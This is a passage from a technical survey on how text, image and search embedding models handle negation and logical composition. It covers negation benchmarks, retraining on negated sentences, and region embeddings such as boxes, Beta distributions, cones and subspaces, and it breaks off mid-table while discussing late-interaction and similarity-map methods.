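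NegBench also has a search task, which adds a sentence such as "There is no cat in the image" to an ordinary caption. CLIP had the right image among its first five results for 54.8% of ordinary captions and 48.0% of the extended ones. CLIP would still have scored 54.8% if it had ignored the added sentence, so a high score on this task doesn't show that a model understands negation. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) makes the related criticism that few images in a gallery of 5,000 COCO images show both what the query asks for and what it rules out, so even simple corrections to the embeddings appear to work well. The paper proposes a replacement, COCO-Confusion, in which every gallery contains such images.

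Alhamoud and colleagues plotted caption embeddings in two dimensions to look for a cause. In CLIP, captions with and without "not" overlapped. A text-only sentence encoder separated them, with the object varying in one direction and the negation in another. The overlap is weak evidence that CLIP's vectors don't encode negation, since the plot leaves out hundreds of dimensions that may encode it. The separation doesn't guarantee good search results either, since all-mpnet-base-v2, a sentence encoder in this family, failed more than 90% of NevIR's items.

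### Retraining text encoders on negated sentences

The usual remedy is to use negated sentences as hard negatives in contrastive training. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, did this with all-mpnet-base-v2. They had GPT-3.5 negate about 31,000 sentences in four ways:

- with "not" on the verb ("is not flying")
- with a word such as "no" or "never"
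- with a prefix or suffix ("non-flying")
- with an opposite ("is grounded")

GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, with words such as "reportedly". Training moved each original sentence's embedding closer to those of its hedged versions and further from those of its negated ones. The table compares the resulting model, HedgeMPNet, with the original model and with NegMPNet, an earlier attempt that mostly negated sentences by simply inserting "not". "Ordinary search" is the average score on the search tasks in MTEB, a standard set of embedding benchmarks.

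| Model | NevIR | ExcluIR | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.1 | 69.3 | 43.1 |
| NegMPNet | 18.1 | 46.8 | 36.1 |
| HedgeMPNet | 40.6 | 73.1 | 35.8 |

HedgeMPNet improved on both negation tests without training on either. Truong and colleagues checked for leakage and found no exact matches between their data and the tests. But the model's score on search, the main use of such models, fell by more than seven points. Gains in classification offset part of that loss, so the average over 56 MTEB datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, and Truong and colleagues describe general performance as still competitive.

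Training on the negated sentences without the hedged ones gave a NevIR score of 35.7 and an even larger loss in search performance. On a smaller set of search tasks, the original model scored 48.5, the negation-only model 30.9 and HedgeMPNet 34.6. Training on only the hedged sentences didn't reduce the search score, which was 48.8, but barely changed the NevIR score. One likely reason for the loss is that pushing a statement's embedding away from that of its negation gives less weight to their shared topic, and ordinary search depends heavily on topic.

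One example suggests that HedgeMPNet does more than react to the word "no". The original model gave "Global warming is real" a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". HedgeMPNet changed these to 0.39 and 0.85, even though the sentence that contradicts the first has no negative word and the one that agrees with it does. NegMPNet seems to have learned something narrower, since it fell below chance on ExcluIR.

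### Tuning on one test and scoring on another

Van den Elsen and colleagues trained models on NevIR's 948 training items. This raised the test score of the bi-encoder multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 from 11.1% to 50.1%, and that of the cross-encoder MonoT5-base from 34.9% to 71.3%.

Training the bi-encoder on either NevIR or ExcluIR did not improve its score on the other. The same was true of ColBERT and of a language model used as a re-ranker. Only the cross-encoder improved on one test after training on the other. Training on both sets together gave every model its best score, or close to it, on both tests. So a bi-encoder can learn both tasks, but the lack of transfer between them suggests that it learns the patterns of each test more than what "not" means.

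Tuning also damaged ordinary search. On MS MARCO, the tuned bi-encoder had an average MRR@10 of 0.06. This metric gives a query 1 point if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place. A model that put a relevant result first for 6% of queries and missed the top ten for the rest would get the same score. In one example, the tuned model no longer matched the name in a query and returned pages about other well-known people.

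Most of this loss in search performance was avoidable. The researchers first stopped training at the point with the best NevIR score. When they instead chose the point with the best average of the NevIR and MS MARCO scores, the bi-encoder got 48.9% on NevIR, about one point lower, and 0.20 on MS MARCO, more than three times as high.

An experiment by Bian and colleagues suggests why training on pairs alone is harmful. They trained a small ranking model to put the right NevIR paragraph above its twin, using features such as search scores and ranks but not the text itself. The training ignored all other paragraphs. The model ranked the right paragraph above its twin for 56.6% of queries, up from 52.3%, but that paragraph's average position fell from 4th to 92nd. When they added eight other paragraphs per query to the training, with lower target grades, the average position returned to 4th and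 the model ranked the pair correctly for 54.5% of queries.

Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this forgetting by mixing about 70,000 exclusionary queries into ordinary training data. With HotpotQA as the ordinary data, the bi-encoder Sentence-T5 rose from 55.4% to 66.8% on ExcluIR, and its results on HotpotQA improved slightly. With Natural Questions, it rose only from 67.8% to 68.0%. None of the retrained bi-encoders scored above 70%. SEAL, which finds documents by generating phrases from them while it reads the query, rose from 60.0% to 78.0% with the same additional queries, so the data alone can't explain why the bi-encoders stopped improving.

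### Retraining CLIP on negated captions

Alhamoud and colleagues made training data for CLIP from CC12M, a collection of about ten million captioned images. A language model, Llama 3.1, suggested things that might plausibly be in each image, an object detector confirmed that they were absent, and Llama wrote captions that mentioned their absence. A further version of the data added multiple-choice questions. They also fine-tuned CLIP on the original captions, which shows how much of the gain comes from more training of any kind. These are the results on COCO, in percent:

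| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary search | Search with a negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

In the search task, retraining on negated captions raised the score by 9.8 points, but retraining on the original captions alone accounts for 6.5 of those points. The gap between ordinary and negated search shrank from 6.8 points to 0.7. This could mean that the model learned to exclude what the query negates, or that it learned to ignore the negated sentence.

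The multiple-choice gains are better evidence, because the original captions lowered that score. Still, skipping whatever follows "not" helps here too, because it turns "includes a dog but not a cat" into "includes a dog", which is enough to choose correctly. Only captions that consist entirely of a denial require more than this shortcut. *HANCLIP* (2026), which also retrains CLIP-type models for negation, reports larger gains on mixed captions than on pure denials for every model it tested. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models partly learn to disregard negated objects. Llama 3.1 also helped word both the training and test captions, so familiarity with its style may have raised the scores.

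CoN-CLIP is a clearer case of a model that learned to pass a particular test. Its training set, CC-Neg, contains captions that falsely say something in the image is absent. A model can do well on such data by rejecting any caption with "no" or "not". *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that CoN-CLIP scores 99.7% on CC-Neg's own validation set but only 25.7% on a test from another source, and that it loses two to three points on two ordinary benchmarks. Plots by Alhamoud and colleagues show that CoN-CLIP had moved the negated captions of all objects towards a single point, which suggests it had learned to recognise that a caption contains a negation, but not what the caption negates.

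The same paper's alternative leaves CLIP unchanged and adds separate components to handle negation. It reached 96.6% on CC-Neg and 34.5% on the other test, so it also lost most of its advantage on unfamiliar data. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) addresses the one-sided training with separate objectives for captions that deny something in the image and captions that deny something absent from it.

### A new text encoder for an image generator

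Image generators also depend on text encoders. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generators with 4,800 prompts, some of which contain negations such as "a non-red cup". Every object in the prompt has to appear, so an image without a cup fails. Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. Of all the statements that the images failed to satisfy, 41.5% were negations where the image showed what the prompt had ruled out.

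Two of the eleven systems were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one with its normal CLIP text encoder and one with NegationCLIP, a CLIP encoder retrained to handle negation. Overall accuracy was 14.5% with the normal encoder and 14.9% with NegationCLIP, a difference within the margin of chance. On single negated statements, accuracy was 44.1% and 44.3%. The two systems also used different settings for how strongly the prompt guides the image, so the comparison isn't exact.

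These scores have no fixed chance level, because a cup may happen not to be red even if the model ignores the negation. This is probably why both versions did better on single negated statements than on positive ones. Stable Diffusion receives a vector for each token of the prompt, so a shortage of vectors is not the problem here. Elfatairy and colleagues suggest that an encoder that separates "red" from "not red" helps only if the generator has learned to use the difference.

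### Whether geometry is to blame

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that a bi-encoder can rank the same document first for two opposite queries when the documents are similar. They assume that documents A and B have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, and that the query "B but not A" scores B above A by at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than about 0.17. From this they derive that the query "A but not B" also ranks B first.

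These assumptions contradict each other, so the proof doesn't apply to any encoder. If a query vector has length one, its scores for two documents can differ by at most the distance between the document vectors, which is no more than √(2ε). For ε = 0.17, this limit is 0.58, but the proof assumes a gap of at least 0.83.

Single-vector embeddings can rank two documents or two captions correctly even when they are similar. If two documents lie at 0 and 10 degrees, a query at −10 degrees is closer to the first and a query at 20 degrees is closer to the second, which would pass a NevIR item. Each NevIR query has one right answer, so two dimensions would be enough for the whole test, by the rule that 2k dimensions are enough to return any k documents.

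The retraining results also count against a strict geometric limit, and against the description in *Bi-MCQ* (2026) of image-text models' failure as "structural rather than data-driven". With the same architecture and the same cosine similarity, CLIP's multiple-choice score differs by 12.6 points depending on whether the added captions contain negations. The tuned bi-encoder likewise rose from 11.1% to 50.1% on NevIR without any change to its geometry. These gains don't prove that a bi-encoder could handle every negation, and the weak transfer between tests shows that current training is far from achieving that.

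Even without retraining, embeddings can hold information about negation that the plain similarity score doesn't capture. Vexler and colleagues left BGE-Large and its vectors unchanged and corrected only the similarity scores for each NevIR query, using the other query in the pair. The share of fully correct items rose from 25.6% to 50.8%. Contrasting the two queries makes opposite rankings more likely, which raises this share even for a model that guesses. Accuracy on single queries is a fairer measure, and it rose from 61.1% to 71.7%. A real search engine wouldn't have the second query needed for this correction.

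## Representing a meaning as a region: boxes, distributions and subspaces

Region embeddings represent each word, sentence or query as a region of space instead of a point. Regions can contain one another and overlap, which distinct points cannot do. They therefore work like the sets that represented statements in the toy world of photographs. One region containing another represents entailment, and both relations are transitive. The overlap of two regions represents "and", and everything outside a region represents "not".

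A computer can't store an arbitrary region of a 100-dimensional space, so each method uses one family of shapes that a limited list of numbers can describe. An operation on these shapes is closed if its result always belongs to the same family. Ren and Leskovec (2020), in *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, want closed operations because a system can combine them in any order and the result takes the same amount of storage however many it applies.

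| Family | "And" | "Or" | "Not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian distributions | Closed | Not closed | Not closed |
| Boxes | Closed | Not closed | Not closed |
| Beta distributions | Closed | Closed, using "and" and "not" | Closed |
| Cones | Not closed | Not closed | Closed |
| Subspaces | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Closure guarantees only that the result has the right form. The result can still be the wrong region, as in most of the difficulties below.

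### Gaussian embeddings

Vilnis and McCallum (2014), in *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, give each word a bell-shaped distribution. Its mean μ is the word's position and its variance σ² measures how far it spreads. To test whether A entails B, they use the KL divergence, which is low if B's distribution is high wherever most of A's lies. In one dimension it is

KL(A, B) = ½ [ σ²(A)/σ²(B) + (μ(A) − μ(B))²/σ²(B) − 1 − ln(σ²(A)/σ²(B)) ]

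Suppose "dog" has mean 1 and variance 1, and "animal" has mean 0 and variance 4. The divergence is 0.44 from "dog" to "animal" and 1.31 from "animal" to "dog", so the score depends on the order of the two words.

Vilnis and McCallum trained such distributions on about three billion words of text, without labels showing which words entail which. Specific words such as "joviality" and "electroclash" ended up with small variances, while broad or ambiguous words such as "mix" and "mind" had large variances. Word frequency doesn't fully explain this, since some fairly rare names of musical genres also had large variances.

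But KL divergence is only a rough substitute for inclusion. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as A becomes much narrower than B. If "poodle" has mean 1 and variance 0.01, it lies well inside "animal", but its divergence from "animal" is 2.62. That is twice the divergence for the false claim that animals are dogs, so no single threshold can accept the true claim and reject the false one.

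Multiplying two Gaussian densities gives another Gaussian after rescaling, so multiplication can serve as "and". No similar operation exists for "not", because a density that is low near "dog" and high everywhere else on an infinite line would have an infinite total, and a distribution must add up to 1.

### Boxes and Query2Box

A box is a range of values in each coordinate. Ren, Hu and Leskovec (2020), in *Query2box*, describe it by a centre c and an offset o:

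Box = all v with cᵢ − oᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ cᵢ + oᵢ for every i

If the box for "dog" spans 0 to 4 in the first coordinate and 0 to 2 in the second, and the box for "brown" spans 3 to 6 and 1 to 5, their overlap spans 3 to 4 and 1 to 2, which is also a box. Two boxes can also be separate, unlike the regions of order embeddings, which always overlap. But two boxes combined rarely form a single box, and the space outside a box is not a box.

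Query2Box, the system in the paper, answers questions about knowledge graphs, which Hamilton and colleagues had queried with points. Each item in the network is still a point, but each query is a box. To find out where Canadian citizens with a Turing Award graduated, the system works as follows:

1. It starts with two boxes of size zero, at "Canada" and "Turing Award".
2. For the relations "citizen" and "win", it adds learned numbers to each centre and offset, which moves and enlarges the boxes.
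3. It combines the two boxes into one for "and".
4. It moves and enlarges that box again for the relation "graduate", and ranks items by their distance from the result. Distance inside the box counts for less than distance outside it.

The third step uses a learned operation instead of computing the exact overlap. The new centre is a weighted average of the old centres, with weights from a neural network, and the new offset is the smallest of the old offsets multiplied by a learned factor between 0 and 1. Ren and colleagues consider this more expressive and robust than the exact overlap, but it brings back the problems of averaging. If one box runs from 0 to 2 and the other from 8 to 10, they don't overlap, but equal weights produce a box centred at 5, outside both. *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (Chen, Hu and Sun, 2021) credits Query2Box with obeying the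 law that "A and B" implies A, but only the exact overlap is guaranteed to obey it, not the learned version.

Boxes still did better than points. On FB15k-237, a standard knowledge graph, Query2Box ranked 26.8% of the correct answers in the top three, against 23.0% for a point-based system with the same number of parameters. The test counts only answers that depend on at least one fact missing from the training data, so the systems had to guess facts as well as combine them. When Ren and colleagues forced all boxes to be the same size, the score fell to 20.7%, below the point-based system's. The benefit therefore comes from letting the size vary with the query, since some queries have many more answers than others.

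For "or", Query2Box keeps one box per alternative and measures the distance to the nearest box. Ren and colleagues prove that a single shape could not represent every "or" query unless the number of parameters grew with the number of items, because "or" can combine separate answers into almost any set. The number of boxes grows quickly when a query joins several "or" conditions with "and". "(A or B) and (C or D)" needs four boxes, and twenty such two-way conditions would need more than a million.

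### Beta distributions

To add "not", Ren and Leskovec confine their distributions to the numbers between 0 and 1, where a density can be high almost everywhere without having an infinite total. A Beta distribution has two positive parameters, α and β, and a density proportional to

x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1)

A Beta embedding is a list of (α, β) pairs, each defining a Beta distribution. Negation replaces α and β with 1/α and 1/β, so negating twice restores the original. For example, the distribution with parameters (2, 2) has a hump in the middle, and its negation, (0.5, 0.5), is low in the middle and high at both ends. *Approximate Answering of Graph Queries* (2023), an overview, credits Beta embeddings with the first approximate query-answering models to handle "and", "or" and "not" together.

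However, the rules for "and" and "not" give the wrong result when combined. The system computes "and" as a weighted average of the parameters. With equal weights, (2, 2) and its negation average to (1.25, 1.25), which is nearly flat. "A dog and not a dog" should describe nothing, but a nearly flat distribution covers almost everything. No choice of weights can fix this, because every distribution adds up to 1, so none can be empty. The completely flat distribution, (1, 1), is also its own negation.

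Chen and colleagues point out two further failures. An item can match "A and B" better than it matches A, because the average of A and B may lie closer to the item than A does. And an item's score for a negated query doesn't always fall as its score for the original query rises.

*GammaE* (2022) replaces the Beta distributions with Gamma distributions and reports better results on negation, which it attributes to reducing a "boundary effect".

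### Cones as arcs of a circle

*ConE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a different kind of cone from the hyperbolic ones. Each coordinate of an embedding is an arc of a circle, described by its width and the direction of its midpoint. To negate an embedding, the method moves each arc's midpoint to the opposite side of the circle and changes its width from w to 360° − w. An arc from 0° to 60° becomes one from 60° to 360°, which is the rest of the circle.

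This complement is exact only for a single coordinate, although the paper describes it as exact and the best version of ConE has 800 coordinates. An item belongs to a region only if it lies within the arc in every coordinate, so the true complement contains everything outside at least one arc. ConE's version contains only what is outside all of them. With two coordinates and arcs of 90°, the region covers 1/16 of the space and ConE's complement covers 9/16, leaving 6/16 in neither.

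ConE's "and" is also approximate. The overlap of two wide arcs can be two separate pieces, so ConE uses a learned average much like Query2Box's. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with the true overlaps for 8,000 random pairs of regions. On average, the learned and true regions shared 61% of the area they covered together. For queries with no answers, the arcs should have had an average width of zero but had one of 1.74 radians, compared with 2.50 for queries with more than five answers. The widths still differed enough to distinguish the two kinds of query in most cases.

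### Fuzzy vectors

Chen and colleagues' own system, FuzzQE, uses vectors rather than geometric regions. A query vector has coordinates between 0 and 1, and an item vector has positive coordinates that add up to 1. The score is their dot product. "And" multiplies two query vectors coordinate by coordinate, and "not" subtracts each coordinate from 1, as in the toy world.

Suppose the query "dog" is (1, 0.5, 0) and a photograph is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The photograph scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for "dog". It scores 0.2 for "not a dog", which is (0, 0.5, 1). The two scores always add up to 1 because the photograph's coordinates add up to 1. The logic is not exact, since "a dog and not a dog" becomes (0, 0.25, 0) instead of zero, but the score for "A and B" can never exceed the score for A.

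The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of all five approaches on FB15k-237, in percent, where 100 would mean that every correct answer came first. Each figure is an average over either the nine types of query without "not" or the five types with it.

| System | Queries without "not" | Queries with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Points (Hamilton and colleagues) | 16.3 | – |
| Boxes (Query2Box) | 20.1 | – |
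| Beta distributions | 20.9 | 5.5 |
| Cones (ConE) | 23.4 | 5.9 |
| Fuzzy vectors (FuzzQE) | 24.2 | 8.5 |

The systems differ in size and design, so small gaps in their scores mean little. But the best results come from single vectors compared by dot product, which suggests that well-behaved operations matter more than the shape of the embedding. An experiment that trained models only on single facts supports this. FuzzQE scored 6.6 on queries with "not", while Beta embeddings scored 0.5. *Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering* (2021), which also borrows its operations from fuzzy logic, reports better results than Beta embeddings on most types of negated query.

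Scores are low for all queries with "not", even though each one also contains a positive condition. This may be partly because training included only a tenth as many queries of each negated type as of each type without negation.

### Subspaces and their projectors

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region that passes through the origin. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, by Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, represents each word or sentence as a subspace, with more dimensions for more general meanings. In the paper's example, "man on a boat" is a plane containing one direction for a man fishing on a boat and another for a man on a boat who is not fishing. "Is fishing" is a second plane. The two planes meet in a line, which represents a man fishing on a boat.

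The computer stores a subspace as a projector, a matrix P that moves any vector to the nearest point in the subspace. If the columns of a matrix X are independent vectors that span the subspace, then

P = X (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ

The trace of a matrix, Tr, is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, and for a projector it equals the number of dimensions of the subspace. The inclusion score measures how much of A lies in B:

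inclusion of A in B = Tr(P(A) P(B)) / Tr(P(A))

It is 1 exactly when A lies entirely inside B, and 0 when the two are at right angles. If the subspaces line up with the coordinate axes, their projectors have only 1s and 0s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Using the toy world's vectors as the diagonals gives (1, 1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (1, 1, 1, 0) for "animal". The inclusion of "dog" in "animal" is then 2/2 = 1, and the inclusion of "animal" in "dog" is 2/3.

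The three logical operations are:

- **"Not A"**: the subspace of all vectors at right angles to A, with projector I − P(A), where I is the identity matrix.
- **"A and B"**: the intersection of the two subspaces. The product P(A)P(B) is its projector only if the order of multiplication makes no difference. Otherwise one has to repeat the product indefinitely.
- **"A or B"**: the span, which contains every sum of a vector from A and a vector from B.

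Subspaces are hard to train because the number of dimensions is a whole number, and training works by small adjustments. Moreira and colleagues therefore use a "soft" projector:

P̃ = X (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

This gives each direction a weight of s²/(s² + λ), where s is the strength of that direction in X. With λ = 0.2, a direction of strength 2 has a weight of 0.95 and one of strength 0.1 has a weight of 0.05, so training can add or remove a dimension gradually. But the logic becomes approximate. If all the weights are 0.9, a sentence's inclusion in itself is 0.9 instead of 1.

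For sentences, the paper adds a small network to an ordinary transformer to turn the token vectors into up to 128 vectors of 128 numbers each, which become the columns of X. Training on SNLI pushes the inclusion score towards 1 for entailment and towards 0 for contradiction. A separate network classifies pairs as neutral or not.

Subspaces barely improved accuracy on SNLI. With the larger encoder, they separated entailment from everything else with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for both boxes and a classifier on ordinary vectors.

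Subspaces did well on WordNet. When training included a tenth of the indirect relations between nouns, they scored 94.3 and shadow cones scored 89.4. With half of the indirect relations included, subspaces scored 95.5 and shadow cones 97.0. The comparison is uneven because each noun's subspace had 16,384 trainable numbers, while the other methods had ten dimensions per noun. For HyperLex, people rated from 0 to 10 how far one noun is a type of another. Subspaces reached a rank correlation of 0.68 with these ratings, and a Gaussian method with 50 dimensions reached 0.59.

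### The compound-hypothesis test

Moreira and colleagues then tested the operations on compounds that the models had not seen in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model from Google, wrote premises such as "Two children are sitting on a red picnic blanket, eating sandwiches". For each premise, it also wrote two hypotheses that follow ("People are eating", "People sitting on a blanket") and one that contradicts it ("People sitting directly on the grass"). The researchers checked about 200 examples by hand and kept 150. Each gave four compounds:

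- eating and on a blanket (follows)
- eating and not on the grass (follows)
- eating and on the grass (contradicts)
- eating and not on a blanket (contradicts)

The result is 300 pairs with "and" and 300 with "and not". These are the AUC scores, in percent, with guessing at 50:

| Method | "And" | "And not" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors (four versions) | 83 to 91 | 49 to 69 |
| Boxes (two versions) | 90 to 92 | – |
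| Subspaces (four versions) | 95 to 97 | 90 to 96 |

Much of the gap on "and not" comes from the crude operations used for ordinary vectors, averaging for "and" and subtraction for "and not". The classifier had only received vectors of whole sentences, and the researchers did not encode a sentence such as "People are eating and are not sitting on the grass". The test therefore shows that subtraction is a poor way to negate a sentence vector, but it does not show whether the encoder can represent a negated sentence.

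In the subspace method, the inclusion of a premise in "not B" is just 1 minus its inclusion in B, because Tr(P(A)(I − P(B))) = Tr(P(A)) − Tr(P(A)P(B)). An ordinary classifier could do the same by subtracting its probability for B from 1. The evaluation excluded every example on which a baseline misjudged one of the simple hypotheses, so running the vector classifier on each hypothesis separately and combining its yes-or-no answers with ordinary logic would have labelled all 600 pairs correctly.

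Boxes have no score for "and not" because the complement of a box is not a box, but the score doesn't require one. The part of the premise's box that lies in A and outside B has a volume equal to

volume(premise and A) − volume(premise and A and B)

and both terms are volumes of boxes. The number of terms can double with each further negation, so this is practical only for short queries.

Training on the SNLI labels gave the model much of what the negation operation needs, although the paper describes the logical behaviour as emerging without explicit supervision. The training data included contradictions but no compounds. Training pushed a premise's subspace towards a right angle with that of any hypothesis it contradicts, and "not B" is by definition the subspace at right angles to B.

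What the test does establish is that sentence subspaces can be combined into a new one that gives sensible scores.

### Where subspaces depart from logic

Take a plane with a horizontal axis H, a vertical axis V and the diagonal line D between them. In ordinary logic, "D and (H or V)" always means the same as "(D and H) or (D and V)". This is the distributive law, and it holds for any sets. For subspaces it fails:

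1. H and V together span the whole plane, so "H or V" is the plane, and "D and (H or V)" is D.
2. D meets H only at the origin, so "D and H" is empty apart from the origin. The same is true of "D and V".
3. "(D and H) or (D and V)" is therefore just the origin.

The cause is the operation for "or", which takes the span of H and V instead of their union. The span contains every vector between the two lines as well as the lines themselves. If H stood for "cat" and V for "dog", "cat or dog" would therefore include things that are neither.

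Negation has a corresponding problem. V is the complement of H because it contains every vector at right angles to H. A vector along the diagonal lies in neither and has an inclusion score of 0.5 for both, although every photograph either shows a cat or doesn't. Intermediate scores may be useful for vague or uncertain cases, and SNLI's neutral pairs did tend to score around 0.5. But the complement is not logical negation, because the subspace for "not a cat" leaves out most of the vectors that are outside the subspace for "cat".

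In practice, the system replaces the true intersection with the plain product P(A)P(B), which introduces errors. H and D intersect only at the origin, so the trace should be 0, but the trace of their product is 0.5. The inclusion score can even be negative. For example, a line at 0 degrees scores −0.125 for inclusion in the product of lines at 60 and 120 degrees. The paper's error bounds don't cover these errors because they compare the soft product with the exact product, not with the true intersection.

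All these problems disappear if every subspace lines up with the same set of axes. Each subspace then amounts to a list of chosen axes, so the operations follow the ordinary laws of logic, even though union and span still differ as sets of vectors. This approach has the same limitation as Schockaert's constructions, since 128 axes give only 128 possible worlds, enough for seven independent properties. Tilted subspaces allow far more distinct meanings in the same space, but the laws of logic no longer hold for all of them.

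### A projector is a point in a larger space

Writing the rows of a 128 × 128 projector one after another gives a list of 16,384 numbers, of which 8,256 determine the rest because the matrix is symmetric. The trace of P(A)P(B) equals the dot product of the lists for A and B. A subspace embedding is therefore also a point embedding in a space with many more dimensions.

The inclusion score becomes a dot product too, if one side is divided by its trace:

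inclusion of caption in query = [ list(caption) / Tr(caption) ] · list(query)

Each text has one list as a query and a rescaled list as a document, so the score depends on which text is the query. You and colleagues got the same effect with separate query and document vectors. The limits on which sets of documents a dot product can return still apply, but with more dimensions.

A caption's score for "not a dog" is 1 minus its score for "dog", so the negated query ranks captions in exactly the reverse order, as a reversed vector would. The query for "A and not B" is more useful. It is the list for P(A) minus the list for P(A)P(B), which removes from A only what it shares with B, much as Widdows's projection does for single vectors. The contribution of the subspaces is a rule for computing such a query from its parts.

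### Speed, storage and use in search

The dot-product form lets subspaces use standard search software, which answers one of the objections to using region embeddings for large collections. In the timing test on image captions, subspaces took 0.5 milliseconds per query and Poincaré embeddings took 3.6, which the paper describes as nearly eight times faster. But the subspace search used an approximate index, while the Poincaré search compared the query with every caption. When the subspace search did the same, it took 3.4 milliseconds. The test did not include ordinary vectors, which can use the same kind of index.

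Encoding a caption in large batches took 0.68 milliseconds instead of 0.56, but storage increases much more. At four bytes per number, a full projector takes about 66 kilobytes, compared with 3 for a vector of 768 numbers, so the test's 155,070 captions alone would need about 10 gigabytes instead of 0.5. Dropping weak directions made projectors up to four times smaller with little loss of accuracy on WordNet and SNLI. The approximate index compresses each caption much further, to 64 bytes plus some overhead, but the timing test doesn't measure how many correct results the search still finds after this compression.

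The paper also shows a few example searches for photographs using compound queries, but reports no scores for them. The system builds each compound query from intersections and complements of query subspaces, then compares it with the subspace of each photograph's caption. The evidence for all the families of regions comes from benchmarks such as WordNet, SNLI and knowledge graphs, not from search engines in everyday use.

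## Keeping more than one vector, or reading both texts together

A search system can compare texts without reducing each one to a single vector. It can store a vector for every token, pass both texts to one model together, or split a query into parts and search for each. All of these take more computation per query than a single dot product.

### One vector per token

Late interaction, introduced with the ColBERT model in 2020, keeps a separate vector for each token. For each token of the query, the system finds the document token with the highest dot product, and it then adds up these best matches:

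score(Q, D) = Σ max (q · d)

The sum runs over the query's vectors q, and the maximum over the document's vectors d. The maximum works like "or" and the sum roughly like "and". Agarwal and colleagues use this in their proof about queries such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". In a simplified version, each attribute of a product has its own vector at right angles to the others, and the query has one vector per condition, such as (red + blue)/√2. A red cotton shirt scores 0.71 for colour and 0.71 for material, or 1.41 in total. A red and blue silk shirt scores 0.71 for colour and nothing for material. If the query's vectors were added into one vector, and each shirt's likewise, both shirts would score 1.41, because red and blue would both count. With real token vectors the matches are less clear-cut, so a strong match for one word can make up for a weak match for another.

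The computation grows with the length of both texts. Comparing a 10-token query with a 200-token document takes 2,000 dot products instead of one. *SIMQ* (2026) counts the work for a whole collection as query tokens times documents times tokens per document. *Argus-Retriever* (2026) notes that storage is often the bigger problem. At 128 numbers per token and four bytes per number, a 200-token document takes about 102 kilobytes, compared with 3 kilobytes for a single vector of 768 numbers. *PyLate* (2025), a software library for these models, offers a compressed index and a way of merging token vectors, and reports that merging halves the storage with no loss in accuracy. A common way to save time is to find candidates with a fast approximate search and compute the exact sum only for those (*AMES* (2026)).

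A single vector needs many dimensions to reproduce these scores. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) proves that for some documents with m vectors each, single vectors need at least (ε²m)^(c/ε) dimensions to match every score to within an error ε, for some constant c. A search engine only needs the right order, though, and Agarwal and colleagues show that single vectors with m dimensions can rank the right documents first in Jayaram's example. Their proof about "and" and "or" is stronger evidence for search because it concerns ranking.

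### Why the sum of best matches does not express "not"

Suppose that someone searches for a person who likes apples but not bananas. Ann likes apples, and Ben likes apples and bananas.

| Query token | Best match for Ann | Best match for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| apples | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| not | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| bananas | 0.4 (with "apples") | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Ben wins because of the fruit that the query rules out. Reversing the query's vector for "bananas" doesn't solve this. Its dot product with Ben's "bananas" would be −0.9, but only the maximum counts, and that would come from another token. In general, adding a vector to a document can only raise its score or leave it unchanged, so no query can lower a document's score for containing something extra.

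*Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (Edy, Conti and Macé, 2026) points out that this holds strictly only for causal encoders, which compute each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. In a bidirectional encoder, the word "bananas" can also change the vector for "apples", so Ben's score could fall. The paper studies a related side effect, a bias towards long texts. In a collection of 56,718 passages, the wrong passages retrieved by a causal late-interaction model were much longer than the correct ones, while those retrieved by a causal single-vector model were closer to the correct ones in length. Bidirectional late-interaction models had trouble only with unusually long or short passages.

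Agarwal and colleagues' full construction does handle "not", by giving each document a vector for every attribute it lacks as well as every attribute it has. Ann's document would then contain a reversed "bananas" vector for the query to match. The LIMIT collection has 1,848 things that people can like, so each person would need 1,848 vectors, although nobody likes more than 50 things. Ordinary encoders produce vectors only for words in the text.

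Results on exclusion queries are consistent with this. On ExcluIR, Zhang and colleagues found that ColBERT ranked the right document above the excluded one for 55.6% of queries after training on HotpotQA and 60.0% after training on Natural Questions, where random guessing would give 50%. The bi-encoder GTR scored 57.4% and 68.3%, respectively. But ColBERT did better than GTR on HotpotQA's ordinary questions, finding 73.6% of the right documents in its first two results, compared with 61.8% for GTR.

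### Dense similarity maps

Kang and colleagues, who argued that no single-vector CLIP can be ideal, propose to keep all the token similarities instead of only the best ones. Their method has four steps:

1. CLIP, left unchanged, produces a vector for each token of the caption and each patch of the image.
2. The system fills a table with the cosine of every token-patch pair.
3. It replaces the rows for words such as "left of" with fixed random numbers, one pattern per word, because CLIP's own vectors for these words carry little useful information.
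4. A small neural network with two convolutional layers turns the table into a score.

The network never receives the image or the caption, only the table. Kang and colleagues trained it on about 20,000 examples, fewer than CLIP processes in a single training step. These are the results in percent for the version trained on COCO photographs, next to the CLIP model it builds on:

| Test | CLIP | Similarity maps | Chance |
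|---|---|---|---|
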